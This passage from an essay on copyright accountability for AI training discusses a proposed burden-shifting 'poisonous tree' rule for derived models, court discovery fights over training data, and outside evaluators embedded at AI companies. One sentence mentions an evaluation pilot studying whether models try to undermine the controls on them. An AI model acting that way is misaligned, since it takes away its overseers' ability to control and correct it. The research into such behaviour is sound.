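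1. A court rules that the training of the original model infringed copyright and that no defence, such as fair use, applies.
2. The claimant shows that a later model is "principally derived" from the original. Starting from its weights, merging with it or imitating it as a "teacher" would count, and so would relying on its outputs for a material part of the training data.
3. The court then presumes that the later model is tainted, and the developer has to prove otherwise.
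4. The developer can do so by documenting an independent, lawful lineage, or by showing that retraining or unlearning has removed the taint.
5. If the developer fails, the court chooses a remedy in proportion to the harm. It could disable one component, order royalties or, in exceptional cases, order the model's destruction.

The argument for moving the burden of proof to the developer is that only it has the records. US patent law already does something similar when a manufacturing process is hidden from the patent holder. In the invented case, the auditor learned where the sorter's labels came from only because she could read internal usage logs.

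The proposal would change existing law, because copyright liability generally depends on whether the final product infringes, not on whether someone broke the law while making it. The legal scholar Mark Lemley has warned that a broad poisonous-tree rule could penalize valuable products that infringe nothing. He proposes weighing the infringer's state of mind, how easily the owner could detect the infringement, and how much the final product adds of its own. Mukherjee and Chang reply that these factors are unworkable for chains of models, and that estimating the relative contributions would be "deep speculation". That seems too strong for small models, since the auditor measured the notes' contribution to the ticket sorter by relabelling and retraining. Mukherjee and Chang are probably right about a general-purpose model with thousands of uses.

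Critics may also say that the rule would discourage innovation, especially by small firms that can't afford detailed records. Mukherjee and Chang answer that developers could replace individual components, that standard certificates for lawful datasets would reduce costs, and that the present uncertainty may deter small firms more than the rule would. The rule also leaves fair use intact, because it affects later models only if the original training was not fair use.

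The rule does not define "material" with a number, so developers would not know whether 5% of synthetic training data is too much. It also depends on a court ruling against the first model, and many disputes settle before a ruling. The OkCupid settlement would not have triggered the rule, even if the claim had concerned copyright.

### Who gets to look

The auditor in the invented case has almost all the access she could want, but real outsiders usually have to fight for it, often through a lawsuit. In a joint letter to the court from News Plaintiffs and OpenAI, the publishers suing over ChatGPT say that identifying which of their works OpenAI used is "foundational to these cases".

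OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers search its training data on two virtual machines. Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly deleted evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (2024) reports that the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November 2024. On 14 November, OpenAI engineers mistakenly erased the search data on one machine. They recovered most of it, but without the folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could no longer use it to trace where the publishers' articles had been used in training. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented its ability to search its training datasets. An auditor should ask at the start how the developer's own staff search the data, and should keep dated copies of her results if the rules allow.

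Those rules can be strict. In a copyright case that authors brought against Anthropic, the parties' proposed *Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) provided for a secure room and a computer with no internet connection. The computer would hold a directory of the training data with brief descriptions of its layout. This setup is enough for searching files, but statistical tests and retraining also require the model and a lot of computing power. Courts sometimes order broader access. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an order requiring OpenAI to give a group of authors a complete training dataset under security rules.

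Since October 2026, some outside evaluators have also worked inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture from this access. Training data is neither expressly excluded nor expressly covered. Anthropic also says the arrangement is not a way for other organisations to obtain information about the company, so a publisher could not use METR to find out what happened to its archive.

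Evaluators may also be unable to publish their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic lists training information as too commercially sensitive to publish, so it would probably make similar redactions to a finding about training data.

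Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI terms from November that give four outside organisations access to "training and evaluation data" where an assessment needs it. But the assessments concern alignment and safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to selected models, tests and transcripts, and states that this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Neither company's published terms assign an evaluator to check whether the company obtained its training data lawfully.

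Mukherjee and Chang suggest a procedure that would suit such a check better. The developer would first give its dataset lists, licences and model lineage to the other side's lawyers and experts under a confidentiality order. If these didn't settle the dispute, the court would appoint a neutral expert to test the model in private and report only the conclusions. In the invented case, the first stage would be enough to show that the data was used for the help-desk model, but the chat model would need the second stage because it has no log.
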